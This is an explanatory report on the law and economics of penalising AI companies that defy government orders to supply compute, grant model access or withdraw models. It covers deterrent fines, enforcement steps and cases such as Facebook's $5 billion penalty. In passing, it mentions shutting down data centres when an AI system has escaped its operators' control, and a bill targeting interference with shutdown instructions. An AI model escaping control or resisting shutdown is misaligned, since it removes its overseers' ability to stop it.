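# Penalties for Disobeying Government Orders on AI Compute and Model Access

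## Orders on compute and model access, and what it takes to enforce them

Governments can order an AI company to hand over computing capacity, give officials access to a model, or take a model off the market. Such an order is binding on the company it names, which may face fines, a court injunction, criminal charges, or the loss of contracts and licences if it refuses. Most of the law behind these orders is older than the AI industry. Perez (2026) found in *The Law of Stop*, a law article on the power to halt dangerous machines, that the US Congress has passed no statute on stopping AI systems. American officials have instead used export controls, defence procurement law and emergency powers over the electricity grid.

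Compute is the processing capacity, mostly AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, so a government that wants to use a model needs either the weights or a company willing to run the model for it.

### Three kinds of order

A compute order is a binding demand that a company supply, reallocate, limit or switch off compute. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes that the president use that Korean War-era statute to make chipmakers fill the government's orders for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, ahead of everyone else's. An order can also require a shutdown. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need the ability to shut down a data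 centre in an emergency, such as when it is running an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

An access order is a binding demand that a company let the government use or inspect a model. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, would let the Energy Secretary demand an advanced model's weights, and a developer that refused would owe at least $1 million a day. The European Commission can already demand access under the EU's AI Act. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened the AI developer Anthropic with an order under the Defense Production Act, then apparently dropped the threat, according to the legal news site Lawfare.

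A restriction order requires a company to withhold a model from some or all users, or to shut it down. In the clearest real example, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, and the company switched both off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

A single order can restrict both compute and model access. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, covers large AI companies and contemplates throttling a model's compute as well as cutting off its users.

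The nearest real case to a compute order concerned data centres' electricity. On 24 January 2026, during a winter storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*, which let the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort against blackouts. The ten-page order contains most of what an order needs. Wright cited a statute, found that an emergency existed, stated the duty, told ERCOT to report within a day of using this authority, and set the order to expire after three days. He listed no penalty, so the Department would have had to look for one in the underlying statute if a data centre had kept its generators off. The property news site Bisnow reported that demand stayed low enough that the grid operators did not ask data centres to run them.

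### How an order differs from a rule

An agency that wants to punish a company for breaking a rule has to show that the rule covered that company and its conduct. An order removes most of that argument because it names one company and one act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, enforces both rules and orders, and describes the difference in an overview of its powers (FTC, 2025). To win a penalty for breach of one of its trade rules, the FTC must prove that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that a court can infer this knowledge from the circumstances. A company already under a final FTC order owes a penalty for each violation, and the agency does not have to prove that the company knew the law. If the FTC wants to hold a company to a decision it reached against somebody else, it must prove actual knowledge, typically by showing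 that it had sent the company a copy of that decision.

Narrowness can also help an order survive in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal judge blocked the halt, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. But narrowness can also make an order easier to evade, as Perez's account of what happened next shows. The department withdrew its moratorium and issued a second one to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the ruling because the injunction had covered only the first moratorium. An AI company ordered to withdraw one model could try the same thing by releasing a near-identical model under a new name.

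Timing also matters to enforcement. A fine for last year's pollution can still deter pollution next year, but an order to cut off a model during a cyberattack, or to let officials test a model before its release, has little value if the company complies a month late. A company that delays may therefore get most of what it would have gained by refusing outright, even if it later loses every argument.

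### Types of sanction

A civil penalty is money that a company owes the state for a violation, and it doesn't require a criminal conviction. A criminal penalty requires a prosecution and proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it can send individual executives to prison. Even the possibility of prosecution affects behaviour. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought Anthropic would most likely respond to a formal order by complying under protest and going straight to court, because the Act carries criminal penalties.

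Lawyers also separate coercive sanctions from punitive ones. A coercive sanction ends once the company complies, as when a judge jails a witness until the witness produces a document. A punitive sanction is a fixed penalty for past conduct, and later obedience does not reduce it. A daily penalty has features of both. It stops growing when the company complies, but the company may still owe for the days before that.

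Whether a penalty applies per violation or per day matters as much as its size. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a bipartisan federal bill of June 2026 that would impose a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. If a company ignored an order for thirty days and a court treated that as one violation, the company would owe $1 million. The AI Kill Switch Act caps the penalty for defying an emergency order at $20 million per day, or $600 million over the same thirty days. Drafters can turn a per-violation cap into a daily one with a single clause. *15 USC 3414*, an enforcement provision for natural gas law, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Hawley's $1 million a day is a minimum, so officials could not settle on a token sum.

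Who imposes the penalty also matters. An agency can usually act faster than a court, but in the United States the constitutional right to a jury trial limits what an agency can do alone. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own in-house hearings. On 4 June 2026, the Court upheld the penalties that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues to telephone carriers, on the ground that they are not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the reasoning. A carrier that receives an FCC penalty order may choose not to pay. No interest accrues, the FCC may not hold the unpaid sum against the carrier in other proceedings, and the carrier owes nothing until the Justice Department wins a fresh trial, before a jury if the carrier wants one.

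It is unsettled how far this right to a jury extends beyond securities fraud, because the Court recognises exceptions for certain public matters, including foreign commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Homeland Security Secretary assess its daily penalties after a hearing, and the text does not provide for a jury. A company fined under the Act could argue that it was entitled to one.

### From legal authority to payment

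Enforcement starts with legal authority and proceeds through an order, a deadline, detection of disobedience, a formal finding and a sanction, ending in collection or compliance. A company can slow the process at nearly every step, and sometimes the government itself stalls it.

Before officials can issue an order, they need a statute that authorizes it, and they usually have to make a finding of fact that the statute requires. Under Lieu's bill, the Homeland Security Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct by an AI system that killed ten people or did $100 million of damage. For an order on GPUs under the Defense Production Act, as Dodge reads it, the president would have to find that the chips are scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise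 meet its needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. Often no suitable statute exists. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system.

Once they have the authority, many agencies can issue an order without asking a judge, and the company can challenge it in court only afterwards. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 by an emergency order that took effect at once, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. The FTC's ordinary process is far slower. It files a complaint, an administrative law judge tries the case, the commissioners hear any appeal, and the final order generally binds the company 60 days after the agency serves it. The agency can ask a court for an injunction in the meantime.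 A company's obvious response to an order is to seek a stay, which would suspend the order during review. Lieu's bill would give a company 48 hours to petition the Secretary and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but the petition would not suspend the order.

Deadlines for complying with orders vary widely. Anthropic had 90 minutes in June 2026, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. A company that ignores an FTC demand for a special report has thirty days after a notice of default before daily penalties begin. Such grace periods suit paperwork better than AI models, which a developer could release before enforcement starts. The Secure AI Act, a July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, 21 days before release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026),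 by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the Attorney General would have to give notice and allow seven days before starting enforcement. A developer could therefore release the model without providing access and still have seven days after receiving notice before enforcement could begin.

Next, someone has to detect the disobedience. Anyone with an account can tell whether a company has withdrawn a public model. Deletion is harder to verify, because a company can copy weights quickly and an outsider cannot readily confirm that no copy survives. When the FTC ordered the photo-app company Everalbum in 2021 to delete the models it had built from users' faces, the agency relied on the company's own sworn statement. Under Lieu's bill, the company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary would then have to check by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or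 other forensic review. A shutdown order may also require officials to find the hardware. That is manageable if the system is in a few known data centres but much harder, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* acknowledges, if it has spread to personal computers.

An agency or a judge must formally find a violation before penalizing a company, and the company has a right to be heard. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to give reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing before assessing a penalty. The hearing delays the penalty but need not reduce it, because the cap applies to each day of the violation. A company that kept disobeying while it spent three weeks contesting the finding could also be penalized for those three weeks.

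Many US agencies cannot sue for penalties themselves and must refer cases to the Justice Department, whose lawyers may decline them for lack of staff, evidence or interest. Sometimes it is unclear who would collect a penalty. Warner's companion bill on data centres would impose fines of up to $100,000 a day for knowingly misreporting such things as water and electricity use, but King & Spalding found that it names no federal regulator to collect them in states that choose not to enforce it.

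Collecting a penalty can take years. The Justice Department has five years from an FCC penalty order to sue for payment, and the Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now decline to pay and wait to see whether it does. Where officials can only impose fines, a developer that can afford a daily penalty may pay it and still withhold its model weights. To compel compliance, the government generally needs a court order. When a company violates a final FTC order, for example, the judge who assesses the penalty can also issue a mandatory injunction, and disobeying the injunction is contempt.

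## When a fine changes a company's decision

A company that receives an order can compare what it would gain by disobeying with what disobedience would probably cost. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham analysed this comparison in 1789. The modern treatment starts with Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 economics article, which assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders need not differ from other people in temperament, only in what they stand to gain and lose. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) surveyed the work that followed, including its application to firms and their employees, in *law, public enforcement of*.

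### The deterrence condition

Take a company that cares only about money and is neutral towards risk, so that a one-in-four chance of losing $400 million worries it exactly as much as a certain loss of $100 million. Let G be its gain from disobeying, p the chance that a sanction follows, F the fine, and L the other losses that come with the sanction, such as cancelled contracts. The expected cost of disobedience is p(F + L), so the company disobeys when

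G > p(F + L).

Dividing by p and subtracting L gives the fine at which disobedience stops being profitable:

F = G/p − L.

The minimum deterrent fine is the amount at which a company expects neither to gain nor to lose by disobeying an order, so a real fine has to be slightly higher. Suppose that disobeying is worth $100 million, the chance of a sanction is 25%, and the company has nothing else to lose. The minimum deterrent fine is then $100 million divided by 0.25, or $400 million. A fine of $300 million is three times the gain, but its expected cost is only $75 million, so the company would still come out $25 million ahead on average.

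The chance that a company pays the fine, p, covers every step between disobedience and payment, so it can be only 25% even when an order names one company and one act. If officials have a 90% chance of detecting the disobedience, a 70% chance of bringing a case once they detect it, and a 40% chance of then winning and collecting, p is about 25%. A company that disobeys an order publicly can still face a low p if it has good lawyers.

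Other losses reduce the fine that a government needs. If the sanction in the example also cost the company $300 million in contracts, a fine of $100 million would be enough. If it cost $400 million in contracts, the fine could be close to zero. Some customers may leave as soon as they hear that the company has refused, whether or not a sanction follows. If the company is certain to lose $60 million this way, disobedience is worth only $40 million, and the minimum deterrent fine falls to $160 million.

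Under this condition, a company whose gain is larger than F + L will disobey even if officials punish every violation, because p cannot exceed 1. For example, if a statute caps the fine at $50 million and a company would gain $100 million by disobeying, hiring more inspectors will not deter it unless it has something else at stake.

If the cap on fines is not the problem, a government can raise either the fine or the chance of imposing it. Becker showed that an equal percentage increase in either has the same effect on a risk-neutral offender. A risk-averse offender responds more to the size of the fine, and one who enjoys risk responds more to the probability. Raising the fine is cheaper for the state, because raising the probability takes more investigators, lawyers and court time.

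Deterrence weakens if investigations sometimes wrongly clear a company that disobeyed, because the expected fine falls. It also weakens if officials sometimes penalize a company that obeyed, for example one that deleted its model weights but cannot prove it, because companies then save less by obeying. In Polinsky and Shavell's version, with p now the chance of an investigation and no losses besides the fine, a company disobeys when G > p(1 − a − c)F. Here a is the chance of wrongly clearing a guilty company, and c is the chance of wrongly penalizing an innocent one. If both errors happen 10% of the time, the minimum deterrent fine in the example rises from $400 million to $500 million.

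Settlements also weaken deterrence, since a company settles only if it expects to do better than at trial. F should therefore be the amount the company expects to pay, which may be far below the statutory maximum.

### Gain, harm and revenue

Much of the economics of enforcement instead bases the fine on the harm that a violation causes. If the harm is h and the chance of a sanction is p, Polinsky and Shavell put the best fine at h/p, because the offender then expects to pay for exactly the harm done and goes ahead only if the gain is larger. With a harm of $40 million and a 25% chance of a sanction, the fine would be $160 million. A company that stood to gain $100 million would disobey, and on this theory it should, since its gain exceeds the harm.

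Fines based on harm suit activities that society wants to continue at a reasonable level, such as driving or manufacturing. They are a poor way to enforce an order. A government that orders a company to withdraw a model has already decided that the model should go, and such a fine would let the company decide instead. To get obedience whatever the company's reasons for refusing, the government has to base the fine on what the company gains by disobeying.

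Revenue appears in neither formula, although public debate about fines is mostly about revenue. Leading AI companies have large revenues, and some are changing very fast. Anthropic's first public filing for its stock market listing, on 26 October 2026, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). An updated filing a week later reported $33.24 billion for the first nine months, compared with $4.59 billion for all of 2025 (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026). About $2.5 billion of the 2025 total came in the first nine months of that year (ABC Color, *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa*, 2026), so revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35.3 billion.

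Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $402.8 billion in 2025, according to Verdict's *Alphabet Q4 2025 net income increases by 30% to $34.5bn*. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion a year at that pace, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The article cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently.

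| Company | Period | Revenue | A $400 million fine as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | $402.8 billion | 0.1% |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $40 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic | Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | 8.7% |

A fine makes obedience the better choice when the fine multiplied by the chance of a sanction exceeds what the company would gain by disobeying. If Alphabet stood to gain $100 million by disobeying an order, with a 25% chance of a sanction, a fine slightly above $400 million would be enough, even though Alphabet takes in $400 million about every nine hours. The same would be true for a company a hundredth of its size. If disobedience were worth $5 billion to Anthropic, the fine would have to be at least $20 billion at the same odds. A fine of 10% of Anthropic's latest annual revenue,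 about $3.5 billion, would leave disobedience profitable.

Revenue is still a useful proxy for the gain from disobeying when an order would take a company's main product off the market. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion works out to roughly $185 million a day, so defying an order to shut down all its models would preserve about that much each day, less the cost of running them. An order to let officials inspect a model might barely reduce sales, so the gain from disobeying it depends less on revenue than on how much the company fears that its secrets will leak.

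Revenue is also easier for officials to observe than the company's gain from disobeying. Revenue appears in audited accounts, whereas the company knows its gain best and has an incentive to understate it. This is a practical argument for a turnover-based fine, whose maximum is a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue. But if the company is growing fast, such a fine can lag behind its current revenue. If a law based the fine on revenue from the last full financial year, a 10% fine on Anthropic in late 2026 would be $459 million, about an eighth of the fine based on the latest twelve months.

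### Delay, inability to pay and rivals

The simple condition assumes the company pays the fine on the day it disobeys, but the gain usually comes first. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $400 million fine paid after five years costs it $248 million in today's terms. At a 25% chance of a sanction, the expected cost is $62 million, well below the $100 million gain. To deter the company, the fine would have to be $644 million, or the law would have to require interest on the $400 million at the company's own rate of return.

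A one-off fine may also not deter long disobedience. Suppose the company gains $2 million for each day it ignores the order. A single fine of $400 million, with a 25% chance of being imposed, outweighs only the first 50 days of gains. A company that plans to hold out for longer will disobey from the start, and once it has incurred the fine, each extra day costs it nothing. A daily penalty of just over $8 million, at the same 25% chance, would outweigh the gain however long the company held out. Polinsky and Shavell use the term marginal deterrence for the general idea that the sanction should rise with the harm, so that even someone who has already broken the law has a reason not to do more harm.

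A fine cannot take more than a company has. If a developer with $200 million in assets faces a $400 million fine, it can lose at most $200 million, and with a 25% chance of being fined, its expected cost is only $50 million. Companies can make this problem worse by moving assets to related firms. When a subsidiary cannot pay, Polinsky and Shavell would place the fine, or at least the unpaid part, on the company that controls it. They also point to sanctions that remove the offender's ability to do harm, such as the loss of the right to operate in a market.

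Revenue is a poor guide to what an AI company can pay. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). But The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors who will fund such losses could presumably fund a large fine. They might become less willing to do so during a long fight with the government, so a company's ability to pay could shrink while the penalty was growing.

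Competition can raise G even if the order stays the same. A company that withdraws a model while its rivals keep selling theirs loses sales, and some of the customers may never return. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that many of its largest customers had no long-term contracts and could stop spending. It also reports that Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model in September 2026 to counter OpenAI's momentum, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. No order was in force, so the episode is not evidence about disobedience, but it shows how strong the pressure to keep up can be.

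Suppose obeying an order costs a company $100 million if its rivals are under the same order and $300 million if they are not. If the chance of being fined for disobeying is 25%, the fine must be at least $400 million to deter the company in the first case and $1.2 billion in the second. An order to the whole industry can therefore work with smaller fines than an order to one company, provided each company expects the others to obey. If one company seems likely to defy the order and take the others' customers, they all have less reason to obey.

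Besides obeying or disobeying a law, a company can keep to its letter while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies ways AI companies might do this under the EU's AI Act, but does not model the company's choice mathematically. In one of its examples, a company adds a human who formally approves an AI system's output, then argues that the system is no longer autonomous enough for the Act to cover it.

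A workaround affects deterrence whenever it costs less than both obedience and the expected sanction. If obeying costs $100 million and a legal workaround costs $20 million, raising the fine from $400 million to $4 billion will not make the company obey. It will only make the workaround even more attractive relative to open defiance. In this case, the government would do better to redraft the order than to increase the penalty.

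### Personal liability for executives

The people who decide whether a company obeys an order do not pay the fine themselves, but they bear part of the cost if they own shares. An executive who owns 1% of the company loses $4 million when it pays $400 million, but also receives 1% of whatever it gained by disobeying, so on those shares the executive has the same incentive as the company. Other rewards can give a manager a different incentive from the company's. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's product launch may have left by the time the company pays.

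The board could correct this by cutting bonuses or dismissing managers who expose the company to fines, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to do so. But a company can punish its managers only financially. A manager with $10 million in savings can cause a $400 million loss, which no pay cut would come close to covering. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that prison for employees can be worthwhile even when the company can afford the whole fine.

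Fining managers personally is a weaker tool than imprisoning them, because the company can agree to reimburse a fine but cannot serve a prison sentence for them. If it reimburses the fine, the company bears the cost as if the state had fined it directly.

A manager's decision has the same form as the company's. If disobedience would earn a manager a $2 million bonus and the chance of prison is 5%, the threat of prison deters a risk-neutral manager who would give up more than $40 million to avoid serving time. Many executives might give up that much. Becker measured the cost of prison as lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption, and people with well-paid jobs lose more earnings. The first years may also hurt the most, partly because of the stigma of having been in prison. If so, a realistic chance of a short sentence deters more than a remote chance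 of a long one.

When the threat of punishing individuals fails to deter, the usual reason is that punishment is unlikely. Many people contribute to a decision in a large company, and prosecutors must prove what a particular person did. Regulators can reduce this difficulty by making individuals answerable in advance, as Britain does with senior managers in finance. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) discuss the British regime in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They warn that autonomous AI weakens the case for holding individuals responsible, because a manager may be unable to foresee or control what a system does.

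This objection is weaker when someone ignores a direct order. The order states what the company must do and by when, so an executive who has read it can hardly claim to be surprised. The objection would apply again if the order were to shut down a system that its operators could no longer control. Personal liability can also deter too much as well as too little. An executive who faces prison may obey an unlawful order that the company would have done better to challenge.

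### Does a fine become a price?

The analysis so far has considered only money, but companies may also obey because they think they should, and some have formal duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Such a duty could lead a company to obey an order when disobeying would be more profitable, or to refuse an order it considers dangerous, even at a loss.

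When a company has motives other than money for obeying an order, a fine might backfire by turning a duty into something the company can buy its way out of. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. The researchers only counted late arrivals for the first four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and made no change at the other four. Parents who came ten or more minutes late owed 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, on top of a monthly fee of about $380. The fine ended at the start of the seventeenth week.

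Late arrivals at the six centres with a fine rose from an average of 8 a week each before the fine to about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks and kept records for each family. Lateness again rose with the fine and stayed high afterwards, and it rose more among families who had already often been late.

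The deterrence condition can explain why such a small fine failed to stop parents from coming late. Detection was certain, but for many parents an extra half-hour was evidently worth more than 10 shekels. However, the condition does not explain why they came late more often than when lateness was free.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The second is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. When the centre imposed only a 10-shekel fine, they concluded that nothing worse was coming, and they had no reason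 to change their minds when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In later survey experiments, by contrast with the Haifa result, respondents who imagined themselves as late parents or as taxpayers became more compliant when the scenario included a fine, and went back to their earlier answers once the fine ended. Answers about imagined situations are weaker evidence than the behavior of real parents, but they are a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

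The explanation from norms probably applies only partly to large companies. They have lawyers to calculate what disobedience would cost, and they don't feel the awkwardness a parent feels in front of a tired teacher. Still, employees and executives have consciences, and a modest fixed penalty could make disobedience look like an ordinary business expense to people who would otherwise have objected.

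The explanation based on information seems more relevant, because it does not depend on guilt. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by refusing an order. The law is vague, and the company fears a sanction that would cost it $1 billion in government contracts. If it puts the chance of being sanctioned at 25%, the expected cost is $250 million, so it obeys. Then the legislature passes a statute with a $100 million fine, and officials make it known that they will impose no other sanction. At the same 25% chance, the expected cost falls to $25 million, and the company refuses. The fine has made disobedience cheaper by replacing a larger, unwritten threat. A legislature can avoid this by stating in the statute that the fine comes on top of other sanctions, but this works only if companies believe that officials would use them.

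## What large fines have done to large companies

In theory, a fine deters a company when its expected cost exceeds the gain from disobeying. Researchers have looked for this effect in real companies for decades, mostly with weak or inconsistent results.

### Studies of corporate deterrence

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of how governments try to prevent corporate crime. They sorted the methods into four groups: passing laws, punishing offenders, regulating companies (for example, by inspecting them), and combining several methods. Regulation was the only single method that significantly reduced offending, though the result varied with the type of study. Combinations of methods reduced offending consistently.

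*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by the same team, found small effects. Its ten estimates of the correlation between punishment and offending across companies at a single point in time averaged 0.083, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that offending falls in perfect step with punishment. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.18, so chance could explain the result. Six similar estimates for combined methods averaged 0.114, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That result is statistically significant, but the two intervals overlap too much to show that combined methods work better than punishment alone. A correlation of 0.114 accounts for only about 1.3% of the variation in offending.

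Studies that follow companies over time make it easier to separate cause from effect. The 2014 review had only two such estimates for punishment. On average they pointed to slightly more offending, though this too could be chance. For regulation, eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a large deterrent effect, while eighteen correlations showed none.

Much of the underlying research is weak. Studies of punishment tended to report more deterrence when they did not control for other influences. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Nearly half of the estimates in the 2014 review concerned environmental offences, so they are also weak evidence of how an AI company would respond to an order to open or withdraw a model.

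### Losses beyond the fine

Karpoff and Lott (1993) argued in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* that a firm caught committing fraud loses far more from the damage to its reputation than from the penalties courts impose. *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, later examined all 585 firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The loss of reputation, meaning lower expected sales and higher costs of contracting and borrowing, was more than 7.5 times as large.

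According to a summary from the University of Washington, for each dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. Bribery seems to have a similar effect. In *Corporate Reputation's Invisible Hand*, lost reputation accounts for 81.8 cents of each dollar that shareholders lose.

The same ratio probably doesn't hold for defying an order. If it did, a $100 million fine would come with another $750 million in losses, and even a modest fine could deter a large company. But a firm that falsifies its accounts has deceived the investors and lenders it depends on, while an AI company that openly refuses an order has not deceived its customers, and some may admire it for refusing.

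### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

The best-known technology fines look very different once they are set against revenue.

| Fine | Company's annual revenue | Fine as a share | Time to take in the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019: $5 billion | $55.8 billion (2018) | 9% | 33 days |
| Amazon, 2021: €746 million | $386 billion (2020) | 0.2% | 19 hours |
| Apple, 2025: €500 million | $391 billion (fiscal 2024) | 0.15% | 13 hours |
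| Meta, 2025: €200 million | $164.5 billion (2024) | 0.14% | 12 hours |

In 2012, the FTC placed Facebook under a privacy order without fining it. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order by deceiving users about their control over their personal data (FTC, 2019). The agency said the penalty was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data security penalty worldwide, in a press release quoted in Pixel Envy's *Details of Facebook Penalty Released by FTC*. Because Facebook settled, there was no appeal to reduce the penalty. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the company paid that year.

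Facebook paid the money, which was for past conduct, within a year of settling. A new order in the same settlement governed its future conduct, requiring it to reorganise its handling of privacy from the board down and to make executives answerable for privacy decisions. In 2023, the FTC alleged that the company, now called Meta, had not fully complied, and proposed tighter restrictions. Meta disputes the allegation. More than six years after the payment, the two sides are still fighting over the company's conduct and over who controls the settlement. In November 2026, Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

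In August 2026, 29 states took Meta to trial over alleged harm to children and teenagers and alleged violations of the federal law on children's online privacy. Meta denied the allegations and settled within days. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) puts the expected payment at $12.2 billion over ten years, or roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. Most of the states' case concerned addictive design, which the earlier $5 billion penalty did not address, so the case does not show that the penalty failed to deter Meta.

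The total could rise by up to $4.9 billion, to $17.1 billion, if certain conditions are met, including comparable safety obligations for other social media platforms. Meta accepted these terms, which fits the argument that a company loses less by obeying an order when its competitors are under the same order.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said Meta's payout mattered far less than the reforms, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*. Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026) also predicts that the required changes will affect Meta's products more than the payment will. It reports that, according to an internal document shown at trial, only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's optional "Take a Break" feature. An order that only required Meta to offer time limits might therefore have changed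 very little. Under the settlement, a two-hour daily limit will apply by default, and only a parent can remove it.

### Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates the largest online platforms and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The European Commission issued its first fines under the Act in April 2025, as Engadget's *Apple and Meta hit with first fines* reported. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying a monthly fee and letting the company use their data for advertising. Each fine was about one-seventieth of the maximum.

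The Commission also ordered Apple to remove the restrictions. Both companies had 60 days to comply or risk daily penalties. In June 2025, around the deadline, Apple rewrote its EU terms to let developers promote outside offers and introduced new fees. It was still contesting the €500 million fine in July 2026, according to Reporter.gr's *Ήττα της Apple στο Ευρωπαϊκό Δικαστήριο για App Store και iOS*. That month it lost a separate case against applying the Act to its App Store and iPhone software, according to Reuters' *Apple loses challenge against EU's rules over App Store, iPhone rules*.

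Apple's direct reason to change its terms was the order, because it would have owed more for each day it continued to disobey. It owed the €500 million fine for past conduct whether or not it changed them. The fine may still have mattered as a warning, since a regulator that has just fined a company seems more likely to fine it again.

In November 2024, while the Commission was still investigating, Meta cut its subscription price from about €10 to €6 a month and introduced a version of its free service that it said used less personal data. The Commission later fined Meta only for the months up to that change, so acting early reduced Meta's exposure. But the Commission was not yet satisfied that the new version complied. In December 2025, it announced that Meta would give EU users a choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026.

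The Commission has kept using the Act, fining Google €890 million in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The fine was about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Apple's appeal could take years. Google lost its last appeal against a €4.1 billion competition fine also in July 2026, eight years after the case began (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*).

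### Amazon's annulled fine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue for serious violations. By January 2026, regulators had imposed about €7.1 billion in fines under it, according to a survey cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). That total counts fines imposed, and regulators can end up collecting much less.

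Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 for using people's data to target advertisements without a valid legal basis. It also ordered Amazon to change the practice, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day of non-compliance. The daily penalty was less than a tenth of 1% of Amazon's average daily revenue, and it would have taken 1,000 days to add up to the original fine. A judge suspended enforcement of the order in December 2021, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746M GDPR fine* (2026).

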